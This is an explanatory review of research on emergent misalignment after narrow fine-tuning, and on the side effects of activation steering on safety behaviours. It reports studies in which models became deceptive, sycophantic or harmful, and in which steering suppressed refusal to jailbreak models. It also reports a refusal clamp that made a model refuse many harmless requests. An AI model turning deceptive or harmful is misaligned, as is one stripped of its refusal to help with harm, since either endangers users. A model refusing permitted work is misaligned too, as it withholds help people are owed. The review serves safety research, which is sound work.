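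Drake and Eberstadt found that smaller updates did more harm in one model, Qwen2.5-32B, which they trained on insecure code with LoRA adapters in every layer. The share of misaligned answers to the eight questions fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, and it was 0.3% when they trained all the weights. Models with higher ranks also replied in code more often, but this doesn't explain the trend, because misalignment among coherent prose answers fell from 15.8% to 3.1% as the rank rose.

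Training all the weights can also cause misalignment. When Drake and Eberstadt trained all the weights on bad medical advice, the same model gave misaligned answers 22% of the time. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 became less aligned after full-weight training on insecure code. The trend with rank didn't appear in smaller Qwen2.5 models, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

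The effect may also depend on which parts of a model LoRA can change. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open models on 13 datasets and found almost no effect in Qwen3.8-27B, whose rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 13.5% to 13.7%. In 48 of its 64 layers, the adapters could not change the part that moves information between tokens. The researchers suggest that this protected the model, but they didn't test the explanation, and in other models a single adapter in one layer has been enough to produce the effect.

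### Why the broad change is easier to learn

Training a model on insecure code could teach it to write flawed code when asked for code, or to be harmful in general. Both the narrow and the broad solution fit the training examples. Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that the broad solution is easier to learn because it is more efficient (training error falls further for the same amount of change to the weights) and more stable (error rises less when the trained weights are disturbed). Training tends to find solutions that need only small changes and survive disturbance, so it finds the broad one by default.

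Drake and Eberstadt tested whether misalignment is a shortcut to predicting the training examples. They computed a direction for misalignment as a difference of means, added a little of it to the untrained model, and measured how the prediction error on those examples changed. The slope was −0.52 for insecure code and about zero for a random direction, so becoming more misaligned made the insecure code easier to predict. After training all the weights, the slope was −0.004. They conclude that a low-rank update has too little capacity to build a separate skill for writing flawed code, so it uses the misalignment already represented in the model.

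The slope for secure code was −0.37, about 70% of −0.52, yet secure code didn't make the model misaligned. The direction may therefore partly reflect something that helps with any code. Ranking four training sets by the slope left after training gave the correct order for the amount of misalignment, but this slope can't be used to forecast misalignment because it is measured after training.

Changing the learning rate schedule doesn't easily produce a narrower solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice using different schedules. They found no run that fitted the training data equally well and was meaningfully better aligned.

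### Data, task and learning rate

Stopping training early helps in some cases. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models during training on insecure code and looked for the last copy with no significant misalignment. In the seven runs that ended in misalignment, that copy had learned 93% of the coding task on average. For GPT-4o, where they couldn't save copies, they cut the learning rate to 3% of its default. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

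With medical advice, early stopping could not prevent misalignment in any model while keeping 90% of what it had learned. Financial advice is also close to the behaviour being tested, which may explain why new learning schedules didn't help Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues. Developers also have to test for misalignment during training to know when to stop, and a difference that is not statistically significant can still be real. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

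The format of the training data matters as well as its content. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote examples in a different format, such as turning bad medical advice into code that returns it, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average (*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, 2026). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that wrong advice in any of eight fields, from law to car maintenance, misaligned GPT-4o more than insecure code did. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so filtering out only the obvious errors might not help much.

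Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, compared how misalignment spreads across subjects and across tasks. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, criticism and summarizing), trained a model on bad examples of each combination, and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more to the same task in other subjects than to other tasks in the same subject. A developer who has trained a model on bad medical tutoring should therefore check financial tutoring before medical summaries.

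Li and colleagues could partly predict which prompts would draw harmful answers after training. They recorded the original model's activations on 822 test prompts and measured how far each was from the average training prompt. After training, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Predictions for individual prompts would be less accurate, because they averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported the layer that worked best. Distance did not predict the effect of small changes to a prompt. Paraphrasing a question or adding random tokens could greatly change how harmful the answer was, but the correlation with distance was between −0.23 and 0.07.

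### Removing directions during training

To stop misalignment from spreading without changing the training data, kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, removed chosen directions from the activations while the model trained. The simplest version of concept ablation fine-tuning works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and find the directions along which its activations have changed most.
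2. Read the text that scores highest and lowest on each direction, and pick out the directions that seem to stand for unwanted concepts, such as violence or crime.
3. Fine-tune the original model again, projecting those directions out at every step so that training can't make use of them.
4. Run the finished model normally, with nothing removed.

This reduced misaligned answers 18-fold in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and sixfold in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models still learned to write insecure code. Training on fewer examples left more misalignment for the same amount of insecure code. Removing random directions, or the largest ones without checking what they represented, also worked less well. The choice of component therefore mattered here, unlike in several of the experiments on retraining attention heads.

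The main drawback is the labour of interpreting the directions by hand, since automated interpretation was less reliable. The method also failed on a grammar task in which the researchers couldn't separate the wanted concept from the unwanted one. They warn that a model might learn the unwanted behaviour without using the removed directions, or learn a different unwanted behaviour. Where developers can write examples of good behaviour, the researchers expect that adding those to the training data would work better.

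Drake and Eberstadt tried a less laborious version that needs no reading, removing only their single misalignment direction. In Qwen2.5-32B trained on insecure code, this reduced the share of misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, compared with 4.4% when they removed a random direction. They also tried inoculation, which changes only the prompt, by presenting the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise. Misaligned answers fell to zero, but the share of the model's code that was insecure also fell, from 27.8% to 9.7%, so the model learned less of the intended task.

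Drake and Eberstadt tried a similar intervention on a seven-billion-parameter model trained on bad medical advice. They steered the model away from the misalignment direction during training, and its misaligned answers rose from 24% to 50%. The rate rose in all three training runs, but never when they steered along random directions. They think training strengthened the misalignment direction to compensate for the steering. Some researchers do the opposite and add an unwanted persona vector during training, to reduce the pressure on the model to learn the trait.

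Removing a misalignment direction found in one model may also make another model more misaligned. Li and colleagues took a misalignment direction from a version of Olmo-3.1-32B trained on insecure code and removed it from a version trained on bad medical advice. Misaligned answers rose from 4.48% to 15.28%, while removing the medical version's own direction lowered them to 1.30%. Both versions came from the same original model and seemed to have the same problem, so a developer could easily have expected the first edit to help.

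Tests can also miss misalignment that an intervention has hidden rather than removed. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on insecure code mixed with examples of good behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 looked aligned on the standard questions with every mixture tested. But when the instructions mentioned coding, it gave more misaligned answers the more insecure code its training data contained.

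### Repairing a model after training

Orgad and colleagues reduced emergent misalignment by pruning a model beforehand, but a developer may discover the problem only after training. In a small experiment posted on a forum in August 2026, a researcher repaired a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to give bad medical advice. While the model ran, the researcher replaced the outputs of 17 of its 784 attention heads with the original model's. The number of safe answers to 36 medical questions rose from 3 to 27, close to the original's 30. Removing a single direction produced only 10 safe answers. Accuracy on easy science questions stayed at 100%.

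The bad training had changed MLP weights, but the search for components to restore selected only attention heads. A developer who inspected the most heavily changed weights would have missed the components whose restoration helped most. The result comes from one training run and one automatic judge, and the repair needs both models in memory. In a Llama model, a similar repair raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model.

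More training can also repair a misaligned model, and the benefit seems to spread easily. When Askin and colleagues trained their misaligned models on good examples, almost any combination of subject and task brought misalignment close to zero across a broad set of prompts. However, the ease of such repairs may depend on superficial features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to repair a model almost at once, but most of this effect came from a difference in response length. Once the researchers had evened out the lengths, further training could make the model misaligned again.

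### When good behaviour spreads

Training for good behaviour can have broad effects too. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour in a test built on fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test results but not the results of separate audits.

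Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was less optimistic, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts could both be right, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that models learned little beyond the test from some kinds of example. Askin and colleagues' broad repairs may have been easier because they restored behaviour the models had already learned.

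### Different shifts in different models

A single misalignment rate can hide which behaviours have changed. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours on 3,202 test items, leaving out items on the same subject as the training data. They calculated each shift as

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means the behaviour now appears in every answer. The table gives averages over the 13 training sets for four of the models.

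| Model | All eight behaviours | Deception | Sycophancy | Discrimination | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.698 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.172 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.224 | 0.105 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.032 |

Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B had similar averages, but only Qwen became noticeably more sycophantic. Gemma-4-31B looks almost unaffected apart from deception. The deception figures are easy to misread because the models already gave deceptive answers to 46% to 70% of the items before training. For Gemma-4-31B, a shift of 0.425 therefore means a rise of roughly 13 to 23 percentage points.

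The standard eight questions missed some of these changes. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of zero on them across the eight models, but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Some of the measured shifts may also reflect lost ability, since Ministral-3-14B, which had the largest shifts, lost almost seven points on general benchmarks.

General benchmark scores can also be misleading about misalignment. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two models on answers written in an "evil" character, and two on merely incorrect advice. The evil versions became much more misaligned, but their MMLU scores barely changed. Incorrect advice lowered the scores but produced almost no misalignment, partly because the study counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or promoted illegal or unethical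 acts.

When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same prompts but with good answers, the average shift was close to zero. Fine-tuned models in public use are less predictable. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B that other people had made for various purposes. They compared how readily each version and its original model complied with harmful requests in 13 categories.

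Within the same category, some versions became safer and others became riskier. In four categories, including political persuasion and financial harm, the most common result accounted for only about 45% of measurements. That result was almost certainly "largely unchanged", so more than half of the measurements showed a noticeable shift. Some of these versions may have been trained to comply with harmful requests, so some of the shifts may not have been side effects.

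Yoshida and colleagues also trained adapters that made a fine-tuned model report how its own safety had changed. For new models and new categories, the best adapter's answers ("safer", "unchanged" or "riskier") were correct 56% of the time for Qwen and 52% for Gemma. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48% and 51%.

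## Steering one safety behaviour and watching the others

Steering one safety behaviour often changes others, though developers can switch steering off at any time. In SteeringSafety, a benchmark published in 2026, some of the largest side effects were on social behaviours such as sycophancy. Reasoning, which developers usually check, hardly changed. Several methods reduce the side effects by limiting when or how far steering acts, but none removes them entirely.

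### Bias features in Claude 3 Sonnet

An early test, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), used 29 features from a sparse autoencoder trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Most concerned social bias or politics. The researchers added one feature's direction at a time to the residual stream, at strengths from −20 to 20. For all 29 features, accuracy on two knowledge tests, MMLU and PubMedQA, hardly changed at strengths between −5 and 5 but fell sharply outside that range.

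The *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024) gives an example of steering too hard. The researchers amplified a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" and asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. At strength 5, the model wrote "she" and added a note about women in nursing. At strength 12, it wrote about elementary-school teachers instead.

Even within the safe range, features affected more than their labels suggested. Moving a "pro-life" feature from −5 to 5 raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed that share by only 3.9 points. The "gender bias awareness" feature raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%.

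The increase in gender bias is also surprising, since one might expect awareness of bias to reduce it. Anthropic explains that a feature's label describes the texts in which the feature is active, not the effect of turning it up.

Some side effects were beneficial. Turning up a "multiple perspectives" feature reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested, including age bias by 17%, without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. A "neutrality" feature also reduced bias but lowered accuracy somewhat.

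The link between abortion and immigration also appears without steering, so it may not be a fault of steering. When Durmus and colleagues prompted the model to generally oppose abortion, it gave anti-immigration answers 51% of the time, compared with 16% when they prompted it to generally support abortion rights. People who hold one of these opinions often hold the other, and the model has presumably learned this from their writing.

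The 29 features included one for refusal, but none of the five evaluations measured whether the model refused requests.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to strengthen refusal in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model. They asked the model how to make a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. They then clamped candidate features, holding each one's activation at a fixed value whatever the prompt, and kept the one that increased refusal most reliably.

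The table compares two clamp values with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before answering. All figures are percentages.

| Measure | Unsteered | Clamped at 10 | Clamped at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused (WildGuard) | 58.3 | 90.7 | 96.0 | 69.5 |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeeded | 55.9 | 42.7 | 32.6 | 29.4 |
| Harmless requests refused (WildGuard) | 6.0 | 40.6 | 68.4 | 18.1 |
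| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 21.6 | 36.4 | 45.6 | 55.2 |
| MMLU | 68.8 | 58.6 | 36.0 | 68.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 65.0 | 60.1 | 53.8 | 67.2 |
| GSM8K | 82.5 | 70.0 | 35.6 | 83.5 |

Some over-refusal was predictable, because the clamp pushes towards refusal on every prompt. The drop in knowledge and mathematics scores is harder to explain. The researchers found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers, so the drop came from more wrong answers. On MMLU, the model chose option C far more often than any other.

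To check whether the damage was specific to the refusal feature, the researchers clamped a feature for Western philosophy instead. General ability could fall further than with the refusal feature, and one answer credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore probably comes from forcing a feature to a high value, not from a conflict between safety and ability. The autoencoder's reconstruction errors can't be the cause, because the researchers added them back.

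A smaller test on Llama-3.1-8B had similar results. Refusals of harmful WildGuard requests rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, and MMLU accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1%. The paper gives the same figure, 60.65%, for refusals of harmless XSTest requests and for GSM8K accuracy, so one may be a misprint.

These losses are much larger than Claude's within its safe range. This may be because the Phi-3 autoencoder had only 24,576 features, compared with millions for Claude, so each feature may have covered more unrelated functions. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues suggest that a larger autoencoder might allow more precise steering, but they did not test one.

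### How SteeringSafety scores an intervention

Both of these studies measured only a few other behaviours. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 18 datasets. They grouped the datasets into nine "perspectives":

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias (agreeing with toxic statements about a group)
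- implicit bias (relying on stereotypes)
- intrinsic hallucination (contradicting a text the model has been given)
- extrinsic hallucination (making unsupported claims)
- social behaviours: sycophancy, favouring particular brands, claiming human traits, and encouraging users to keep chatting
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which covers common misconceptions and whether the model distorts a statement when rephrasing it
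- normative judgement, which covers commonsense morality and political views

They steered each model to suppress refusal, or to reduce one of the two kinds of bias or hallucination, and then tested everything else.

DIM and ACE find a direction by difference of means and project it out of the activations. ACE then adds back the average amount of that direction from contrasting examples, so the component returns to a normal level instead of zero. The other three methods, CAA, PCA and LAT, add a direction to the activations.

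Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves, averaged over the datasets for the intended behaviour:

effectiveness = mean of (y′ − y) / (1 − y)

Here y is the original score and y′ is the steered score. A rise from 0.80 to 0.90 closes half the gap to a perfect score, so it counts as 0.5.

Entanglement measures side effects on the datasets for all other behaviours:

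entanglement = √(mean of (y′ − y)²)

This formula doesn't adjust for the original score because Siu and colleagues wanted a one-point change to count the same whether the model started at 99% or 50%.

Squaring the score changes stops rises and falls from cancelling out, but it also removes the distinction between them. Suppose there are four other datasets, and a higher score is better on each. One intervention changes the scores by (−0.10, +0.10, 0, 0), and another, which is clearly worse, changes them by (−0.10, −0.10, 0, 0). Both have a mean square of 0.02 / 4 = 0.005, so both have an entanglement of √0.005, or about 0.071.

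To tell such cases apart, the researchers split the sum:

entanglement² = harm² + benefit²

harm² is the sum of the squared harmful changes divided by the number of datasets, and benefit² is the same for beneficial ones. For the first intervention, each is 0.01 / 4 = 0.0025, so 50% of the entanglement is harmful. For the second, harm² is 0.005 and benefit² is zero, so 100% is harmful.

Squaring also gives large changes extra weight. A 20-point change on one of the four datasets gives an entanglement of 0.10, the same as a 10-point change on all four. This helps find serious failures, but the score can't show how many behaviours changed.

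### Which behaviours changed

The three models, five methods and three broad targets (refusal, hallucination and bias) gave 990 measurements of behaviours that steering wasn't meant to change. Of these, 515 got worse, 343 got better and 132 stayed exactly the same. Harmful changes made up 84.3% of the entanglement, so they were generally larger as well as more common.

The table shows average entanglement in percentage points, with the harmful share in brackets. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harm.

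| Behaviour affected | Suppressing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | – | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | – |
| Social behaviours | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Commonsense morality | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |

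Social behaviours worsened by up to 76 points, and suppressing refusal lowered commonsense morality scores by up to 26 points. Reasoning scores hardly changed, whichever behaviour was targeted. A developer who tested only reasoning would have missed most of the side effects, as with SN-Tune, NeST and the abliterated stock-picking models.

Some of the smaller figures for social behaviours may be noise. Each of these tests has only about 110 prompts, and the automatic judge agrees with people less well than the judges for refusal and hallucination do. Random error increases the measured entanglement, because squaring makes every chance rise or fall positive. But chance would produce about as many improvements as harms, so it can't explain the 99% harmful share after refusal was suppressed, though it could explain more of the 62% and 67% in the other two columns.

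The three columns also show side effects for different amounts of change in the intended behaviour. DIM and ACE closed more than half the gap to complete suppression of refusal in Llama and Qwen, while no method closed 20% of the gap for bias. Steering against bias may look safer partly because it changed the intended behaviour less.

### How predictable the changes were

Hallucination steering shifted one model's political views by up to 25 points to the right and another's by up to 28 points to the left. When the target was intrinsic hallucination, Llama moved right and Gemma moved left, although the researchers used the same data and the same five methods on both.

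Users might notice less of this shift than Siu and colleagues measured. Steered versions of Llama gave no valid answer to about two-thirds of the political questions, and steered versions of Gemma gave none to about a third. The researchers therefore compared the probabilities of the two permitted answers, which shows a leaning even when the model wouldn't have stated one.

The side effects also depended on the method. When the target was extrinsic hallucination in Llama, PCA reduced intrinsic hallucination as well, but CAA made it worse. In an additional experiment, steering Llama towards better moral judgement with ACE or CAA increased both kinds of bias.

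Results were more consistent within one family of models. In Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, suppressing refusal always affected social behaviours most. Testing a small model might therefore give a rough warning about a larger one from the same developer. A finer picture requires measuring more behaviours, and *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* measures 67.

### Suppressing refusal and strengthening it

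The largest side effects in SteeringSafety come from steering models to answer harmful requests, which few safety teams would want to do. Siu and colleagues included this intervention to measure how easily someone could jailbreak the models, and because DIM and ACE were designed for it.

They did not test adding the refusal direction, for two reasons. Earlier work had found that adding it makes a model refuse everything, so the other scores would mean little. The unsteered models also already answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, which left almost no room for improvement.

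The second reason applies only to direct requests. Unsteered Phi-3 Mini refused only 58% of the harmful WildGuard requests, many of which disguise their purpose, and clamping raised that rate considerably. A benchmark with jailbreak prompts would have made it possible to measure both the gain and the side effects.

Strengthening refusal doesn't necessarily reverse the effects of suppressing it. Suppression made models more sycophantic, but more refusal might not make them less so. Strengthening refusal in Phi-3 Mini greatly reduced mathematical performance, while suppressing it in the SteeringSafety models barely affected reasoning. The methods and models differed, but the contrast suggests that developers need to test strengthening and suppression separately.

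### Filtering out disruptive settings

The standard version of SteeringSafety already limits side effects with a KL filter. For each method, the researchers tried a range of layers and, where the method adds a direction, a range of strengths. They discarded any setting that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by an average KL divergence of more than 0.1. From the rest, they chose the one that worked best on the intended behaviour.

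Without the filter, steering was more effective against refusal and hallucination, but entanglement often more than doubled, partly because the steering was stronger. In Llama, LAT got the model to answer only 1% of harmful validation requests with the filter and 58% without it. For PCA, the figures were 7% and 52%. In these cases, the filter had kept side effects low mainly by selecting settings that did almost nothing. In Gemma, the filter rejected every setting of DIM for suppressing refusal, although the best one worked on 72% of requests.

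The filter also compares only the first token of each reply, so it would miss a steered model that began its answers normally and flattered the user later. It doesn't include prompts designed to bring out sycophancy or political opinions either.

### Steering only some prompts

Conditional steering leaves the model alone unless a prompt seems relevant. A method called CAST (conditional activation steering) compares the prompt's activations p with a stored condition vector c:

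h′ = h + αv if cos(p, c) > θ, and h′ = h otherwise

θ is a threshold chosen from examples. For refusal, c should resemble the activations for harmful requests, so a question about cooking would pass through unchanged. The same condition can control projection instead of addition.

In *PatchBench* (2026), adding a refusal direction on every prompt made the model refuse many harmful requests but do noticeably worse on harmless ones. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues proposed steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as suspicious, which might help.

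Siu and colleagues replaced the KL filter with CAST. For refusal, CAST was as effective as unfiltered steering and caused about as much entanglement as KL-filtered steering. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective option and added only a little entanglement. It worked poorly for bias, because questions that test for bias look much like ordinary instructions, so its condition for steering was met too often.

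Conditional steering doesn't make the steering itself more precise. Steering Llama conditionally against intrinsic hallucination still left it partly jailbroken, much more explicitly biased and less accurate on moral questions. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly found that steering another Llama model towards truthful answers weakened refusal, though the effect became severe only at higher strengths. In SteeringSafety, hallucination steering had almost no effect on refusal when the KL filter was on.

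The approach suits refusal because harmful requests are fairly easy to recognize. It may suit sycophancy less well, since a user can express an opinion in any conversation. *ALTSTEER* (2026) lists several alternatives to an on-off condition. AdaSteer adjusts the steering strength for each prompt, SafeSwitch uses a probe to decide when to act, and AlphaSteer learns a steering rule constrained to have little effect on harmless prompts, much as AlphaEdit protects sampled facts.

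### Capping activations

Activation capping acts only when the model's activations leave their normal range. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) developed it in *The Assistant Axis* to stop models from drifting out of their usual role as helpful assistants. They had models play 275 characters, such as a ghost or a consultant, and averaged the activations for each. The assistant axis is the model's average activation when it behaves normally, minus the average over the characters.

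The cap, which is really a lower limit, works as follows:

h′ = h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

v is the axis, scaled to length one, and τ is the limit. If τ is 5 and h·v is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and brings the value up to 5. If h·v is 8, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. Ordinary steering would have added the same amount in both cases.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the values in their recorded responses, which included both normal answers and role-play. They applied the limit to eight neighbouring layers in Qwen3-32B and sixteen in Llama-3.3-70B. They tested the models on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to adopt a persona likely to comply with a harmful request. Capping reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings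 slightly raised a few scores.

Without capping, between 65% and 89% of these jailbreaks worked on the three models in the study, so a 60% reduction would leave roughly a quarter to a third of them still working. The preserved scores are also somewhat favourable, because the researchers chose the layers and the limit using the same benchmarks.

Capping also helped in conversations that went wrong without a jailbreak. In one, a user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The uncapped model called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". Given the same messages, the capped model hedged and didn't encourage the belief. In another, the capped version of Llama recognized a user's suicidal remarks as signs of serious distress, while the uncapped version had endorsed leaving the world behind. These are individual examples in which an AI model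 or a researcher played the user.

The four benchmarks don't cover the abilities that capping seems most likely to damage. Models also moved away from the assistant end of the axis when users asked them to write in a particular voice, which is often a legitimate request. The capped Qwen would still take on a character, but the paper doesn't measure how well capped models write fiction. It also doesn't test for social bias or refusal of harmless requests.

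Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, compared Qwen3-32B's normal activations in 31 languages with the limit set using English. The English average was above the limit, so capping would leave it unchanged. The averages for the other 30 languages were all below it, generally by more in languages with less text on the web. Capping would therefore alter the model's normal state in those languages, even though the limit is meant for unusual behaviour.

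Yoo and colleagues didn't run the capped model in those languages, so it is unclear what users would notice. The change might make answers safer, since steering the model towards the assistant end in nine languages reduced the share of jailbreak prompts that got clear, useful help from 51% to 23%. But the researchers didn't measure whether the model remained as useful for ordinary requests. They suggest setting a separate limit for each language, which would also mean testing for side effects in each one.

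## Forecasting side effects before intervening

Researchers usually discover side effects by changing a model and then testing it. Siu and colleagues, for example, could calculate SteeringSafety's entanglement scores only after steering. With a reliable forecast, developers could choose which behaviours to test, or decide against an intervention before making it. The best forecasts for steering often predict correctly whether a behaviour will increase or decrease, but they predict the size of the change poorly. Forecasts for ordinary training can identify some risky data in advance, but they have badly underestimated one large shift and predicted another in the wrong direction.

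### Measuring every pair of behaviours

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) started by measuring how steering one behaviour changes others. They listed 67 behaviours, including humour, empathy, asking clarifying questions and refusing borderline requests. They recorded the results in a cross-effect matrix, a table with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each affected behaviour. (The paper calls these the source and the target.)

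They built one matrix for each of three small open models, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, as follows:

1. Find a direction for each behaviour, as a difference of means over about 50 pairs of prompts. Keep it only if steering along it reliably changes that behaviour. This left 52 steered behaviours in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen, but all 67 could still be affected behaviours.
2. Find the widest range of steering strengths at which the model still writes coherently, and choose five evenly spaced strengths within it.
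3. Generate four responses at each strength to each of 96 prompts. The prompts come from six sets of 16, such as coding problems, angry customers and requests that sound harmful.
4. Have a separate model, Gemma-4-31B, score every response on all 67 behaviours, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.
5. For each prompt and each affected behaviour, fit a straight line to the 20 scores.

The slope of that line is

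slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

where α is the steering strength, ᾱ is the average strength and s is the score. The average slope over the 96 prompts gives one entry in the matrix. Multiplying it by the width of the range of strengths gives the total change. If steering towards empathy steadily raised the score for humour from 2.0 at the lowest strength to 2.4 at the highest, the total change would be 0.4 points.

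Some slopes will differ from zero by chance, so Ong and colleagues tested each entry with

t = average slope / (standard deviation of the slopes / √96)

With 52 steered behaviours and 66 others, each Gemma model has 3,432 pairs to test. At the usual 5% threshold, about 170 of them would look significant even if steering had no side effects. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which makes the threshold stricter so that, on average, no more than about 5% of the pairs counted as significant are false alarms.

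The measurements were fairly repeatable. Matrices built from two separate halves of the prompts had rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.86, where 1 means identical order and 0 means unrelated orders. In a small check, steering along random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. It is less clear that people would agree with the scores. One researcher rated responses for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and these ratings met the team's standard for agreement with the judge on only four behaviours.

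### Many side effects, one main pattern

Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs were linked, so each steered behaviour had about 22 to 33 side effects on average. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was a 1.09-point increase in unsolicited suggestions when the model was steered to explain its policies more clearly. Some behaviours were much safer to steer than others. In the same model, steering initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while steering the detection of harmful intent affected nine.

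A single pattern, ranging from terse responses to elaborate ones with more examples, explanations and suggestions, explained about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Steering towards almost anything that lengthens an explanation therefore tends to increase other kinds of elaboration too. Response length accounted for at most 19% of the variation in the measured effects, so the pattern isn't simply a result of the judge scoring long answers higher. In unsteered responses, the strongest pattern explained only 9–10% of the variance.

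The pattern is less useful for predicting effects on safety. About half of the significant links came mostly from something other than elaboration. Elaboration accounted for about two-fifths of the combined squared size of the effects on four core safety behaviours in the two Gemma models, compared with three-fifths in Qwen. Knowing that a direction makes Gemma more talkative is, alone, little help in predicting its effect on refusal.

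### Why similarity scores fail

A common way to guess at side effects is to compare two steering directions. If the directions for behaviours A and B have a high cosine similarity, steering A should raise B. But similarity is symmetric:

cos(a, b) = cos(b, a)

A score based on it must make the same prediction for the effect of A on B as for the effect of B on A. But in the matrices, when both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has room for caveats, whereas a model pushed to express doubt stops before giving the details.

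For such a pair, any symmetric score must get at least one sign wrong. It also predicts the sizes of the effects poorly. If A raises B by 0.3 points and B lowers A by 0.1, the best single prediction for both effects is a rise of 0.1, which is off by 0.2 in each case.

Asymmetry only partly explains why similarity performs poorly. A perfect symmetric score would still be 87–91% accurate on pairs with two significant effects, because it would get one sign right in each opposite-signed pair and both signs right in all the others. The real scores performed much worse. On behaviours left out of the fitting, ordinary cosine similarity explained between 1% and 19% of the variance in side effects, depending on the model. The best of several refined versions explained 23%. The best version also varied between models, so a developer would need the full matrix to choose one.

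Similarity to the refusal direction was no better as a safety check. Across the steered behaviours, it did not correlate positively with the measured effect on refusal in any of the three models, so a developer can't assume a direction is safe just because it barely overlaps with the refusal direction.

### The propagation forecast

Ong and colleagues replaced the symmetric comparison with one that treats the two behaviours differently:

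forecast = ⟨Wv, r⟩

The angle brackets stand for a dot product, and the three terms are as follows:

- v is the direction for the steered behaviour, at the layer where steering adds it.
- W is a matrix that predicts activations four or five layers later from activations at the steering layer. Wv is therefore an estimate of what the added direction will have become by then.
- r is a linear probe for the affected behaviour. It predicts the judge's score from activations at the later layer.

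A positive forecast means that the affected behaviour should rise, and a negative one means that it should fall.

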